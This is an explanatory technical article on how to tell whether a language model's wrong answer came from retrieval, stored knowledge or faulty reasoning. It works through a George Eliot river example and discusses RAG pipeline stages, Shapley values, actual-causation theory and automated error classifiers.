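# How to tell whether retrieval, stored knowledge or reasoning caused a language model's wrong answer

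## Where a wrong answer can come from

Error attribution is the attempt to work out which part of a system caused a wrong answer. Many language models can look up documents before they answer, so an error may come from the documents a model retrieved, the facts stored in the model, or the reasoning that connects them. The wrong answer usually looks the same in each case.

A system is asked, "Which river runs through the birthplace of the author of Middlemarch?" The author is George Eliot, who was born in Nuneaton, and the river is the Anker. The system might instead answer "the Sherbourne", which runs through Coventry, nine miles to the south. Eliot went to school in Coventry and lived near it in her twenties. A system can arrive at this wrong answer in at least five ways, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how it works.

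### Answering from the weights

A language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic steps whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Given some text, the network computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights over an enormous body of text so that the tokens that actually came next get higher probabilities. A well-trained network can then complete a sentence about where Eliot was born with "Nuneaton", although nobody entered that fact and the network contains no list of facts that an engineer could check. The facts a model can produce without being given a document are its stored knowledge, and a test that allows no documents is a closed-book test.

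The Middlemarch question needs several stored facts in a row. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how a Claude model answered a similar question, which asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is. The researchers found internal activity representing Dallas being in Texas, followed by activity representing Austin being the capital of Texas. When they replaced the Texas activity with California's, the model's answer changed to Sacramento. This shows that the model used the middle step on that prompt rather than only reciting a memorised answer. The method captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and the result doesn't show how often models work this way.

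Training on the next token rewards guessing, since some token always has to come next. Later training pushes against this. Anthropic found that Claude declines to answer by default, but that recognizing a familiar name switches this default off. When the model recognizes a name but has stored nothing else about the person, it can make something up. George Eliot's name is very familiar, so a model that hasn't stored her birthplace may well name a town anyway.

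A model can also write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Each token it writes becomes input for the next, so a model that has written "Nuneaton" can use it in what it writes next. Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought. It is easy to see why this helps with mathematics, but it also helps with recalling a single fact, which is more surprising because there is nothing to work out. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) gave closed-book questions to three models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. Nearly all the questions needed just one fact. With reasoning on, the models were more likely to produce a correct answer, whether they had one attempt per question or a hundred.

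Some of that gain didn't depend on what the model wrote. When the researchers replaced the reasoning of one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy still rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. Most of the rest came from related facts that the model wrote down while reasoning, which made the right answer easier to produce. When the model invented some of those facts, its final answer was also more likely to be wrong. A chain of thought therefore both carries out reasoning and helps the model recall stored facts, and anyone attributing a wrong answer to one of these has to account for the other.

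The chain of thought is also not a reliable record of the computation. Claude described the school method of carrying the one when asked how it added 36 and 59, but Anthropic found two parallel paths inside the network, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other determining its last digit.

### Looking things up

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, gives the model documents before it answers. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) uses a four-stage pipeline based on a common industry design, which can serve as a standard layout.

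Before any question arrives, the software splits the documents into passages, called chunks, and stores each one in an index with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question comes in, the retriever converts it into the same kind of list and returns the chunks whose numbers are closest. A reranker, which is a separate language model, then reorders those chunks by relevance to the question and passes on only the top few. The generator is the language model that writes the answer from the question and the remaining chunks.

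The Anker can be lost at any of these points. An article on Nuneaton may say that the river runs through "the town", and if the splitter separates that sentence from the rest, the chunk no longer names Nuneaton. Leung and colleagues found a similar failure when they asked their system why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. It missed the chunk with the explanation because that chunk mentioned only "the country". The retriever can also fail because the question contains neither "Nuneaton" nor "Eliot", so the closest chunks are likely to be about the novel. A reranker can place the right chunk just below the cut-off, and the generator can misread the text it receives.

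A fixed pipeline of this sort retrieves text before it writes, whatever the question. *Improving Search Agent with One Line of Code* (2026) contrasts this "retrieve-then-generate" scheme with search agents, in which the language model decides when to search and for what, reads the results, and refines the query. An agent might look up who wrote *Middlemarch*, then where Eliot came from, then which river flows through Nuneaton. According to *A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search* (2026), early RAG used one or a few queries, and people now tend to call the newer systems that search in a loop "deep research" agents. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) reserves that name for agents that compile long reports, and uses "deep search" for looking for particular facts across many web pages. It warns that in both cases, an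 agent's difficulties compound the longer it works on its own.

### Five ways to the Sherbourne

In the simplest explanation, retrieval missed the page the model needed. A fixed pipeline used the question's wording as its search query and returned a synopsis of the novel, a passage on Eliot's schooldays in Coventry and something about the Sherbourne. The generator answered with the Sherbourne, the only river in those passages.

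The model can also give a wrong answer when retrieval succeeds. The retrieved passages might include a legible chunk about Nuneaton and the Anker, and the model might still write "the Sherbourne", perhaps because its weights associate Eliot so strongly with Coventry. A log of this run would show that the right chunk had been retrieved.

The other three explanations don't require any documents. The weights may not contain Eliot's birthplace, in which case the model guesses Coventry and then correctly names Coventry's river.

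The model may also have the birthplace stored in its weights but fail to recall it. It might complete a biographical paragraph with "Nuneaton" but answer "Coventry" when asked directly where Eliot was born. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it in its original context, given the source text up to the missing words. By that standard, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both near the frontier at the time, stored 95–98% of the facts but could not reliably recall 25–33% of them without a chain of thought. Training data probably covers Wikipedia better than any other source, so the results would be quite different for a company's internal records. But if a large recent model gets a fact like Eliot's birthplace wrong, it more likely failed to recall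 the fact than never stored it.

In the last story, the model can recall each fact separately but fails to combine them. It answers Nuneaton when asked for Eliot's birthplace and the Anker when asked for Nuneaton's river, but it answers the Sherbourne when asked the combined question. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) reports failures of this type at rates of up to 18% on two-step questions. The rates are far higher when the model must answer without writing out any steps. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt built two-step questions from facts that models generally know and required an immediate answer. Gemini 3 Pro got 60% right, Claude Opus 4 31% and the much older GPT-4 9.7%. Some of the wrong answers may come from failing to recall one of the facts, but the trend across models suggests that combining facts without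 writing out the steps is a separate skill, and that it is improving.

A network can learn two facts and still be unable to combine them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, showed this by training small eight-layer networks from scratch on invented facts, so that they knew exactly what each network had seen. The networks learned every fact, but they could chain two only if the second had already served as a second step somewhere in training. If it had appeared only on its own, they failed however long training went on. The lower layers still worked out the intermediate item (the equivalent of Nuneaton), but the upper layers had learned only to turn a finished answer into output for that fact, not to look the fact up from an intermediate item. Because these were small networks trained on artificial data, the result may not apply to frontier models.

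Each cause calls for a different repair. If the retriever did not return the right page, the index and retriever need work, such as splitting the documents differently, fetching more chunks or rewriting the query. If the model had the page but did not use it, a better index won't help, and the first things to change are the prompt or the training that keeps the generator to its passages. For facts that are missing from the weights, Calderon and colleagues suggest more training data or a larger model. For facts that are stored but not recalled, they recommend changing later training or letting the model think before it answers, which recovered 40–65% of the facts that their models stored but did not reliably recall. Extra thinking time is also the obvious thing to try when a model has combined its facts wrongly.

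Identifying the stage that caused each wrong answer can help reduce errors. Leung and colleagues sorted their pipeline's 832 wrong answers by stage, then changed how it split documents and how many chunks it passed on. After these changes, it gave 534 wrong answers. They did not try putting the same effort into a stage they had ruled out as a source of errors, so the drop does not prove that the diagnosis helped.

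### Blame by module

Researchers were sorting errors by stage before today's language models existed. The question-answering systems of the early 2000s were chains of separate programs, each with one narrow task, and their builders could read what each program passed to the next. In *Performance Issues and Error Analysis in an Open-Domain Question Answering System* (2003), Moldovan, Paşca and colleagues ran a chain of ten modules on 1,460 questions from TREC, a public evaluation of search systems. For each failure, they used the internal traces to attribute the error to the earliest module that prevented the right answer.

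| Module's task | Share of errors (%) |
|---|---|
| Check spelling and normalise the question | 1.9 |
| Parse the question | 5.2 |
| Decide what type of answer to look for | 36.4 |
| Select keywords | 8.9 |
| Expand keywords with related forms | 25.7 |
| Retrieve passages | 1.6 |
| Filter passages | 1.6 |
| Identify candidate answers | 8.0 |
| Rank the candidates | 6.3 |
| Format the answer | 4.4 |

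Two modules account for 62% of the errors, and the retrieval module itself for hardly any. Retrieval's share depends heavily on how the designers divided the system into modules. For example, one question asked for the murder rate in Windsor, Ontario. The relevant article used the word "homicides", which the system never searched for, and the error was classified under keyword expansion. Leung and colleagues count such vocabulary mismatches as retrieval errors. If the earlier team had also counted errors from every module that shaped the search terms as retrieval errors, retrieval's share would have risen from under 2% to about 36%.

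The percentages in the table also come from a simplified system, without the feedback loops of the full version. In the full version, when a search returned too few passages, the system dropped a keyword and tried again, and when a logic program could not confirm an answer, the system searched with related words. These loops raised the score from 0.421 to 0.572, on a scale where 1 means the first answer is always right, but Moldovan and colleagues write that the loops also complicated the error analysis significantly.

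Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) runs as a chain of stages, like earlier systems, and researchers still attribute an error to the earliest stage that went wrong. Leung and colleagues had annotators label errors this way, then built an automatic classifier to do the same. On 377 confirmed errors, the classifier chose the same stage as the annotators 57.8% of the time.

Search agents' errors are even harder to classify. Suppose an agent relies on stored knowledge that Eliot came from Coventry, searches for Coventry's river, and gets the right page for that query. This looks like a retrieval failure because the agent never received the Nuneaton page, but the retriever worked correctly. This raises two questions. How reliably can we attribute a particular wrong answer to retrieval, stored knowledge or reasoning? And does that attribution still make sense when developers train a single model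 to search, remember and reason together, and reward it only for a correct final answer?

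## What makes a stage the cause of an error

"The retriever caused this error" can mean at least three things: that the retriever was the earliest stage to go wrong, that repairing it would have made the answer right, or that it was responsible to some degree, measured by how much repairing it helps on average across all possible orders of repairing the stages. The cause is usually the same stage under all three definitions when there is a single fault, but it can differ when there are two.

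The earliest fault is the easiest to find, because an engineer can look for it in a log without rerunning anything. But the engineer needs a standard for judging each stage. When the agent searched for Coventry's river, the retriever worked correctly only if its job was to find pages for the query and not for the original question. Looking for the earliest fault can also find a harmless error, such as missing a page whose contents were already in the model's stored knowledge. Moldovan and colleagues avoided this by counting only modules that had prevented the right answer. *DCFA* (2026), which is about diagnosing groups of cooperating agents, defines the "decisive error" as the earliest mistake whose correction could reverse the failure.

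Asking what would have fixed the answer applies the "but-for" test from law, which treats a fault as the cause if the answer would have been right without it. The result depends on what counts as a repair. If the retriever misses the page that gives Eliot's birthplace, a new generator that has memorized the birthplace can also fix the answer, and the old generator then appears to be at fault for the retriever's miss. For replays of agent runs, *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if at least one of several proposed replacements turns failure into success. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) warns that the step blamed can change depending on whether the later steps run again after the repair.

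The averaged version comes from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a team's winnings among its members. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, apply it to the modules of an agent. For a stage *i* in a set of stages *N*, it is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *v(S)* is the accuracy after the stages in *S* have been repaired, so the term in square brackets is what repairing stage *i* then adds to accuracy. The fraction is the proportion of all repair orders in which exactly the stages in *S* come before *i*. With two stages, the formula averages what repairing a stage adds when it is repaired first and when it is repaired second.

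Suppose a two-stage pipeline answers "the Sherbourne" to the Middlemarch question after its retriever returned passages on Coventry and missed the page on Nuneaton. An engineer can repair the retriever by supplying the missing page, or repair the generator by substituting a better model. The earliest fault is always the retriever's, but whether each repair corrects the answer depends on the original generator and its replacement.

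| Old and new generator | Page supplied | New generator | Both | Single repair that works | Shapley value (retriever, generator) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old one insists on Coventry; new one knows Nuneaton by heart | wrong | right | right | generator | 0, 1 |
| Old one would have read the page correctly; new one knows Nuneaton by heart | right | right | right | either | ½, ½ |
| Old one insists on Coventry; new one relies on its passages | wrong | wrong | right | neither | ½, ½ |

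If the old generator answers "Coventry" even when given the right passage, and the new one answers correctly without it, the earliest fault is in the retriever, but the repair test and the Shapley value both identify the generator as the cause. If neither repair works alone, the but-for test identifies no cause, and there is no decisive error in *DCFA*'s sense. The Shapley value can still be calculated, but it is the same whether either repair alone is enough or both are needed.

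### The order of repairs

The same problem appears in accuracy figures for a whole set of questions. Suppose a pipeline answers 40% of them correctly. Repairing only the retriever raises this to 60%, repairing only the generator raises it to 50%, and repairing both raises it to 95%.

| | Points credited to the retriever | Points credited to the generator |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever repaired first | 20 | 35 |
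| Generator repaired first | 45 | 10 |
| Shapley value | 32.5 | 22.5 |

A team that repairs the retriever first will conclude that the generator was the bigger problem, and a team that repairs the generator first will conclude the reverse, because the second repair produces most of the gain in either order. The Shapley value resolves the disagreement by averaging each stage's gain over the two orders, and the two shares add up to the full gain of 55 points. But if there is only money for one repair, the relevant figures are the gains from repairing each stage alone, which are 20 points for the retriever and 10 for the generator. The generator's Shapley share of 22.5 points would be badly misleading for that decision.

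The gap between the orders is the interaction, which is the joint gain minus the sum of the separate gains. Here it is 95 − 60 − 50 + 40 = 25 points.

### What averages hide

An interaction of 25 points doesn't quite mean that a quarter of the questions need both repairs. If we assume for now that a repair never spoils a right answer, every question the pipeline gets wrong falls into one of five groups, whose shares we can label *a* to *e*: only the retriever's repair fixes it (*a*), only the generator's does (*b*), either one does (*c*), it takes both (*d*), or nothing helps (*e*).

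Repairing the retriever alone fixes *a + c*, and repairing the generator alone fixes *b + c*. Repairing both fixes *a + b + c + d*. Subtracting the separate gains from the joint gain leaves *d − c*. The interaction is therefore the share of questions that need both repairs minus the share that either repair would fix, and accuracy figures determine only that difference. In the example, *c* can be anything from 0 to 10 points. These are the two extremes:

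| Share of questions (%) | No question that either repair would fix | As many as possible |
|---|---|---|
| Right from the start | 40 | 40 |
| Only the retriever's repair works | 20 | 10 |
| Only the generator's repair works | 10 | 0 |
| Either repair works | 0 | 10 |
| Both repairs needed | 25 | 35 |
| Wrong whatever happens | 5 | 5 |

Both columns produce accuracies of 40, 60, 50 and 95% and the same Shapley values, but the generator alone causes a tenth of the questions to fail in one pipeline and none in the other. An interaction of zero is also ambiguous, because the stages may fail independently or two large groups may cancel out.

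Keeping the results for each question avoids this problem. Running a question under all four combinations and recording which give the right answer shows which row it belongs in. This works if the pipeline gives the same answer every time. Language models often don't, because the software picks tokens partly at random, so a single lucky run can put a question in the wrong row. Repeating the runs gives a success rate for each combination, but that rate is still an average, now over repeated runs of one question, and it again hides the overlap between the repairs. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) works within this limit and measures how far resampling a step shifts the distribution of outcomes.

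### Repairs that make things worse

The assumption that repairs never spoil right answers reduces the possible patterns of right and wrong answers across the four runs from sixteen to six. Once the four accuracies are known, working out how often each pattern occurs requires one more number with the assumption and eleven more without it.

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) studied a system that writes captions for photographs. A visual detector lists words for what is in the picture, a language model turns the words into 500 candidate captions without seeing the picture, and a reranker chooses one. The researchers had no perfect components to substitute, so they paid crowdworkers to simulate them by correcting the word lists, removing captions that were clumsy or made no sense, and picking the best of the reranker's top ten. Other workers then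 judged the results on 1,000 images.

| Repair | Satisfactory captions (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8 |
| Visual detector | 68.0 |
| Language model | 59.3 |
| Reranker | 73.6 |
| All three | 86.9 |

The system's designers had expected the detector to matter more than the reranker, but the reranker mattered more. This is partly because the reranker comes last, so a person choosing the final caption can avoid mistakes made earlier as long as one of the ten captions is decent.

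One photograph showed a teddy bear wearing glasses, and the detector had wrongly listed "computer". When workers corrected the list, the caption got worse, because the language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses and wrote about a person instead. Correcting the detector's verbs across all the images lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%, and correcting nouns and verbs together did slightly worse than correcting nouns alone (68.0% against 69.1%). These differences, seven and eleven images in a thousand, could be noise. The individual cases are better evidence that correcting one component's output can make the final result worse when a later component has adapted to the error or can't use the correction.

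The separate gains in the table add up to 27.5 points and the joint gain is 29.1, so on average the components of this system have almost no interaction. Yet Nushi and colleagues found captions whose errors they couldn't divide between the components. In one, the detector gave a non-existent blender a low score, the language model built an odd sentence around it, and the reranker chose that sentence anyway. All three definitions of cause more or less assume that each component is either right or wrong, but no component in this example was simply one or the other.

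Experiments on language-model agents have found similar reversals. Yang and colleagues split an agent into planning, reasoning, action and reflection modules, each run by a small Llama model by default, and tested all sixteen combinations of keeping or replacing that model in each module. On algebra problems, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet for planning alone lowered the success rate from 21.6% to 18.4%, presumably because the small model was too weak to carry out Claude's plans. Using Claude for both planning and action raised the rate to 63.2%. In a ticket-booking task, replacing the small model with a much larger Llama in all four modules lowered the success rate from 19.9% to 1.6%.

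Shapley values also depend on which model is the default. When the researchers repeated one task with GPT-3.5 as the default, the values changed. For reasoning, 92% of pairs of tested models stayed in the same order, but for reflection only 58% did, and chance would give about half. A Shapley value measured this way describes an improvement over a particular default, so it is a poor measure of how faulty a module is in itself.

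In *More Is Not Always Better*, Liu (2026) switched components on and off instead of replacing them, and tested all 32 combinations of planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. Each component was a block of instructions in the prompt. On questions that require several facts, a small Llama model with tool use alone averaged 0.233 over ten runs, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match with the right answer. With all five components, it scored 0.177. Planning had a Shapley value of −0.029, compared with +0.177 for tool use.

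Some components seemed to help or hurt depending on which others were present. Adding structured reasoning to tool use lowered the score by 0.068, while adding it to tool use, planning and reflection raised the score by 0.094. But the 0.094 gain came from a single run in which the four-component agent scored 0.254. Over ten runs that agent averaged 0.170, so much of the reversal may have been chance. Liu also found that a formula giving each component one fixed effect predicted the scores of left-out combinations better than a formula with pairwise interactions.

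Liu also claims that building an agent one component at a time would stop too early on maths problems. Liu's own figures don't support this, since accuracy rises from 22% with tool use to 33% when reflection is added and 43% when structured reasoning is added as well. On Claude Haiku 4.5, a stronger model, all the tested combinations scored between 0.395 and 0.398, so interference between prompt components may mostly be a problem for weak models.

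### Two sufficient faults, and a hidden one

Philosophers and computer scientists use the term actual causation for the question of which events caused a particular outcome, given everything that happened. Explaining a single wrong answer is a question of this kind. The usual starting point is the but-for test, which counts an event as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test fails when an outcome has two sufficient causes. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, describe two arsonists who drop lit matches in a dry forest. If either match alone would have burned it down, the forest would still have burned if only one arsonist had dropped a match, so the but-for test counts neither arsonist as a cause of the fire.

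Halpern and Pearl relax the test. On their definition, an event is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- The event and the outcome both happened.
- There is some contingency, meaning a change to other parts of the situation, under which the outcome depends on the event. The change must not interfere with the process that actually led from the event to the outcome.
- The cause contains nothing superfluous. Dropping a match and sneezing is not a cause, because dropping the match is enough.

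Each arsonist's match now counts as a cause, because the fire would have depended on it if the other arsonist had stayed at home. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) later allowed only contingencies that hold variables at their actual values. Under that version, the two matches together are the cause of the fire, and each match is only part of that cause. Under every version, anything that passes the but-for test is a cause.

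A question that needs both repairs can have this structure. The Coventry passages and the generator's own association of Eliot with Coventry each lead to the Sherbourne, so removing one leaves the other in place. *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026), which traces the losses of financial agents to their causes, notes that the Shapley value splits the credit evenly between two such faults. It also looks for the smallest set of repairs that removes the loss. That set contains both stages when both repairs are necessary and only one when either would do, a distinction the Shapley value doesn't make.

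Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, separate them by degree of responsibility. An event's responsibility for an outcome is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that event. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other votes would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the winner's voters has a responsibility of 1. In the pipeline, each stage has a responsibility of 1 when repairing either one would fix the answer, and ½ when both need repair. The retriever's average responsibility over all questions is 32.5 points in one of the two imaginary pipelines above and 37.5 in the other, although their accuracies are identical.

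Chockler and Halpern use "blame" for the degree of responsibility someone should expect an agent to have when they don't know all the facts. If ten marksmen fire and only one rifle holds live bullets, that marksman has full responsibility for the death and the others have none. But if nobody knows which rifle was loaded, each marksman has a degree of blame of 1/10. Similarly, an engineer who has seen only accuracy figures can at best assign a stage blame, rather than responsibility, for a particular wrong answer.

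An earlier fault can also mask a later one. Halpern and Pearl discuss a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it if hers hadn't. Only Suzy's throw causes the damage, even though neither throw passes the but-for test.

A pipeline can fail in the same way. Suppose the retriever misses the Nuneaton page, which the generator would have misread. The retriever alone caused this wrong answer, because the generator never received the page. But supplying the page now leads to a misreading, and replacing the generator still leaves it without the page. Only both repairs together produce the correct answer, the Anker. Two active faults would give the same results, so even a perfect set of four runs (the original, each repair alone, and both together) can't tell a hidden fault from an active one.

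A record of the intermediate steps can show which candidate caused the error. Halpern and Pearl point out that a model of the events can single out one candidate only if it includes a variable whose value depends on which one was the real cause. A court might use the side from which a bullet entered the body. In the bottle example, the variable is whose rock hit, and if the model leaves it out, both throws count as causes. In the pipeline, a log showing that the page never reached the generator is enough to identify retrieval as the cause. The engineer may still care more about the hidden fault, because the pipeline would keep answering "the Sherbourne" even with a perfect retriever.

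### Memories that never arrive

A log can't show how a model would have used something it never received. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, prove a version of this for systems that store memories from past conversations and retrieve a few of them for each query. To decide which memories to keep, designers estimate how much each one helps. A memory can affect an answer only if the retriever returns it, so its usefulness for a query is a product:

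*usefulness = probability of retrieval × effect on the answer once retrieved*

If the retriever never returns a memory for some query, deleting that memory doesn't change the model's answer, whether the memory is worthless or holds the fact the model lacked. Adding and deleting it therefore can't distinguish the two cases. To do that, an experimenter has to intervene on retrieval and put the memory in the model's input.

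This is common. In two tests of long-term conversational memory, the retriever missed 54% and 67% of the memories the questions required. The model also tended to need the missing memories together. In one of the tests, answers scored about 0.2 for correctness when any required memory was missing and 0.73 when the model had them all. Restoring one missing memory at a time would therefore often have no effect.

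Behnam and Wang reserved a few places in the model's context for memories drawn at random with known probabilities, so that every memory under study would sometimes appear there. They checked how often the resulting estimates of usefulness ranked a required memory above one that wasn't required, where guessing would give 0.5. Randomly removing memories from the store gave 0.54, and randomising retrieval gave 0.66. The two methods did equally well for memories that the retriever already returned at least 80% of the time, which supports the claim that missing retrieval was the obstacle. Most memories matter to very few queries, so a single score per memory still leaves out a lot. In the other test, estimating usefulness separately for each query raised the figure from 0.58 to 0.78.

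The experiments ensured that the required memories were eligible for the random places. Behnam and Wang tried three practical rules for choosing the eligible memories, but these selected almost none of the required ones. For now, the method works mainly when someone already knows which memories to test.

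## Sorting errors by what was retrieved

Engineers most often attribute a wrong answer to a stage by checking the log to see whether the passages needed to answer the question reached the generator. This requires no experiment. They attribute the error to retrieval if the passages are missing and to the generator if they are there.

*Graph Topology Meets Energy-Driven Pathfinding* (2026), which presents a new way to select from retrieved documents, sorts about 200 failures this way. In 149 of them (74.5%), the initial search found no document with the needed evidence. The new selection component could lose evidence only in the other 51 or so, and it caused about nine of those failures, or 18%. The paper takes the component's smaller share of all failures, 4.5%, as a sign that it preserves the important facts, but that figure includes the 149 failures that never tested the component.

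The share of errors caused by retrieval varies a lot between systems. *Analyzing Quality-Latency-Resource Trade-offs in a Technical Documentation RAG Assistant Using LoRA Adaptation* (2026) attributes only 19% of a sample of errors to missing passages. In 53%, the model had relevant text but reproduced a detail inexactly, such as a command, field name or version number. Another 24% of the answers were incomplete, and 4% added something unsupported. A small slip can make an answer about technical documentation wrong, so a generator that would do well elsewhere can score poorly here.

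### A classifier that works backwards

Leung and colleagues automated the log check for their four-stage pipeline. Language models do the reading, and fixed rules turn what they find into a verdict:

1. GPT-4o compares the pipeline's answer with a reference answer and decides whether it is wrong.
2. GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, reads all the chunks of the source document and picks those needed to answer the question. It does this ten times, and the chunks it picks more than eight times become the "gold" chunks.
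3. If more than half of the gold chunks reached the generator, the generator caused the error. The same verdict applies if there are no gold chunks, since the documents then probably don't contain an answer and the model should have declined to give one.
4. Otherwise, if the reranker dropped any gold chunk that the retriever had found, the reranker caused the error.
5. Otherwise, GPT-4o mini lists the concepts in the question and checks whether each appears in a gold chunk. If fewer than 80% do, the splitting of the documents caused the error. If not, the retriever did.

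The procedure's result depends mostly on the third step. Suppose the Middlemarch question has three gold chunks, which state that Eliot wrote the novel, that she was born in Nuneaton and that the Anker runs through Nuneaton. If only the first two are retrieved, the generator has more than half of the gold chunks, so the procedure attributes the error to the generator, even though it has no passage about the river. Now suppose that three chunks each contain the whole answer and only one is retrieved. The generator has everything it needs, but the procedure checks an earlier stage for the fault.

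Leung and colleagues set the threshold at half because several chunks may repeat the same information. That makes sense for repeated evidence, but when a question has several steps, each chunk usually holds a different part of the answer, so the generator needs them all.

A further step sorts the errors into sixteen types. Chunks can be too small, too large or cut off from their context. A retriever can miss the relevant text, return loosely related text or match the query's keywords but not its intent. A reranker can drop relevant chunks or rank irrelevant ones too highly. The other eight types are generator errors, ranging from fabricated content to arithmetic mistakes. GPT-4o mini classifies each error ten times, and its most frequent choice is kept. The model was fairly consistent, choosing the same type all ten times for 388 of 832 errors, but its types matched the human labels only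 40.3% of the time.

### Agreement with people

Leung and colleagues produced the human labels themselves. They examined 406 answers that GPT-4o had marked wrong and confirmed 377 as errors. They considered it impossible to hire crowdworkers because the task requires knowing what each stage of a pipeline does. The table compares their labels (rows) with the classifier's (columns).

| | Chunking | Retrieval | Reranking | Generation | Total |
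|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunking | 49 | 13 | 5 | 10 | 77 |
| Retrieval | 24 | 85 | 12 | 40 | 161 |
| Reranking | 6 | 8 | 22 | 10 | 46 |
| Generation | 4 | 21 | 6 | 62 | 93 |
| Total | 83 | 127 | 45 | 122 | 377 |

The 218 errors along the diagonal make up the 57.8% agreement already mentioned. Some of it would occur by chance, and a standard correction for this is Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

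Here *p_o* is the observed agreement, and *p_e* is the agreement expected if the classifier assigned the same number of each label at random. The annotators chose retrieval for 43% of the errors and the classifier for 34%, so by chance both would choose it for about 14%. Adding the corresponding figures for all four stages gives a *p_e* of 0.283. Kappa is then (0.578 − 0.283)/(1 − 0.283), or about 0.41, which is about two fifths of the way from chance agreement (0) to perfect agreement (1). Leung and colleagues don't report this figure, so it is calculated here from the counts in their table.

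An engineer might need to know only whether the error came from the generator or from an earlier stage. Merging the three earlier stages raises raw agreement to 76%, but chance agreement rises too, and kappa stays at 0.41.

The annotators attributed 93 errors to the generator. The classifier labeled 122 as generator errors, and the annotators agreed on 62 of those, about half. They attributed most of the other 60 to retrieval.

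The classifier may be right in some of these cases, because it and the annotators used different definitions. The annotators looked for the earliest stage that went wrong, while the classifier starts at the end of the pipeline and checks whether the generator had most of what it needed. If the retriever misses one of three gold chunks and the generator then misreads the other two, the annotators will label the error as retrieval and the classifier will label it as generation, and both labels will be correct by their own definitions. The paper also doesn't report how often two annotators agreed, so it is hard to say how high an automatic classifier could be expected to score.

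GPT-4o mini did worse when it worked forwards like the annotators, examining the stages in order and stopping at the first fault. It matched the human labels 47.5% of the time and got none of the chunking errors right. It had to judge whether the documents were badly split before seeing how the later stages used the pieces. When it was given all the information at once and asked for an error type, it agreed with the labels on the stage 41.1% of the time. Leung and colleagues kept the design that agreed best with their labels, so its agreement on new errors may be somewhat lower than 57.8%. But GPT-4o mini is a weak model by current standards, and a newer one could well do better.

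The shares also depend heavily on the documents. In the main test, on English documents about finance, law and medicine, the classifier attributed 33% of the errors to the generator. On questions about Wikipedia passages that people had cut into self-contained pieces, it attributed 76% to the generator and none to chunking. On the Chinese version of the main dataset, with nearly the same settings, it attributed 31% to the reranker, compared with 7% in English.

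### What the repair uncovered

Leung and colleagues split the English documents at sentence boundaries, passed more chunks to the generator, and then reran the classifier on the same 3,108 questions.

| Stage | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|
| Chunking | 239 | 88 |
| Retrieval | 262 | 130 |
| Reranking | 59 | 28 |
| Generation | 272 | 288 |
| Total | 832 | 534 |

Errors from the first three stages fell by more than half, but generator errors went up slightly. Fabricated content errors rose from 34 to 53. One possible reason is that the early faults had masked later ones. For example, if the Nuneaton page is missing, there is no way to see that the generator would have misread it.

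The totals fit this explanation. Before the repair, 560 questions failed at an earlier stage, and the generator got 272 of the remaining 2,548 wrong (10.7%). Afterwards, 246 failed at an earlier stage, and the generator got 288 of the remaining 2,862 wrong (10.1%). So the generator may have failed at its usual rate on more questions. At the old rate, the 314 additional questions that reached it would have led to about 33 more generator errors, but the actual increase was 16.

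The totals also fit other explanations. Leung and colleagues write that generator errors stayed similar because nobody had intervened on the generator, but the repair did change its input. The extra chunks may have distracted the generator on some questions it used to get right and completed the evidence on others it used to get wrong. Separating new errors from errors the repair uncovered would require comparing results question by question, and the paper gives only totals. The rise in fabricated content is even weaker evidence, because the classifier's error types rarely match those a person assigns.

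*RECTIFY* (Murugaraj, Lamsiyah and Theobald, 2026) puts the same kinds of checks in a different order. Its tool looks first for confident answers that have no support, then for retrieval faults, then for answers that stray from the passages, and finally for other faults in the writing. It checks retrieval early because it is hard to judge whether an answer is faithful to its evidence when the evidence is poor. An answer with both weak retrieval and a misreading therefore counts as a retrieval error here, but could be a generator error under Leung's rule. The tool keeps a second label for such cases.

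Even within one scheme, the boundary between retrieval and generation errors can be hard to find. Of the 23 error types in RECTIFY, one under retrieval is for relevant chunks that the answer doesn't use, and one under generation is for relevant context that the answer doesn't incorporate. It isn't obvious how to tell the two apart.

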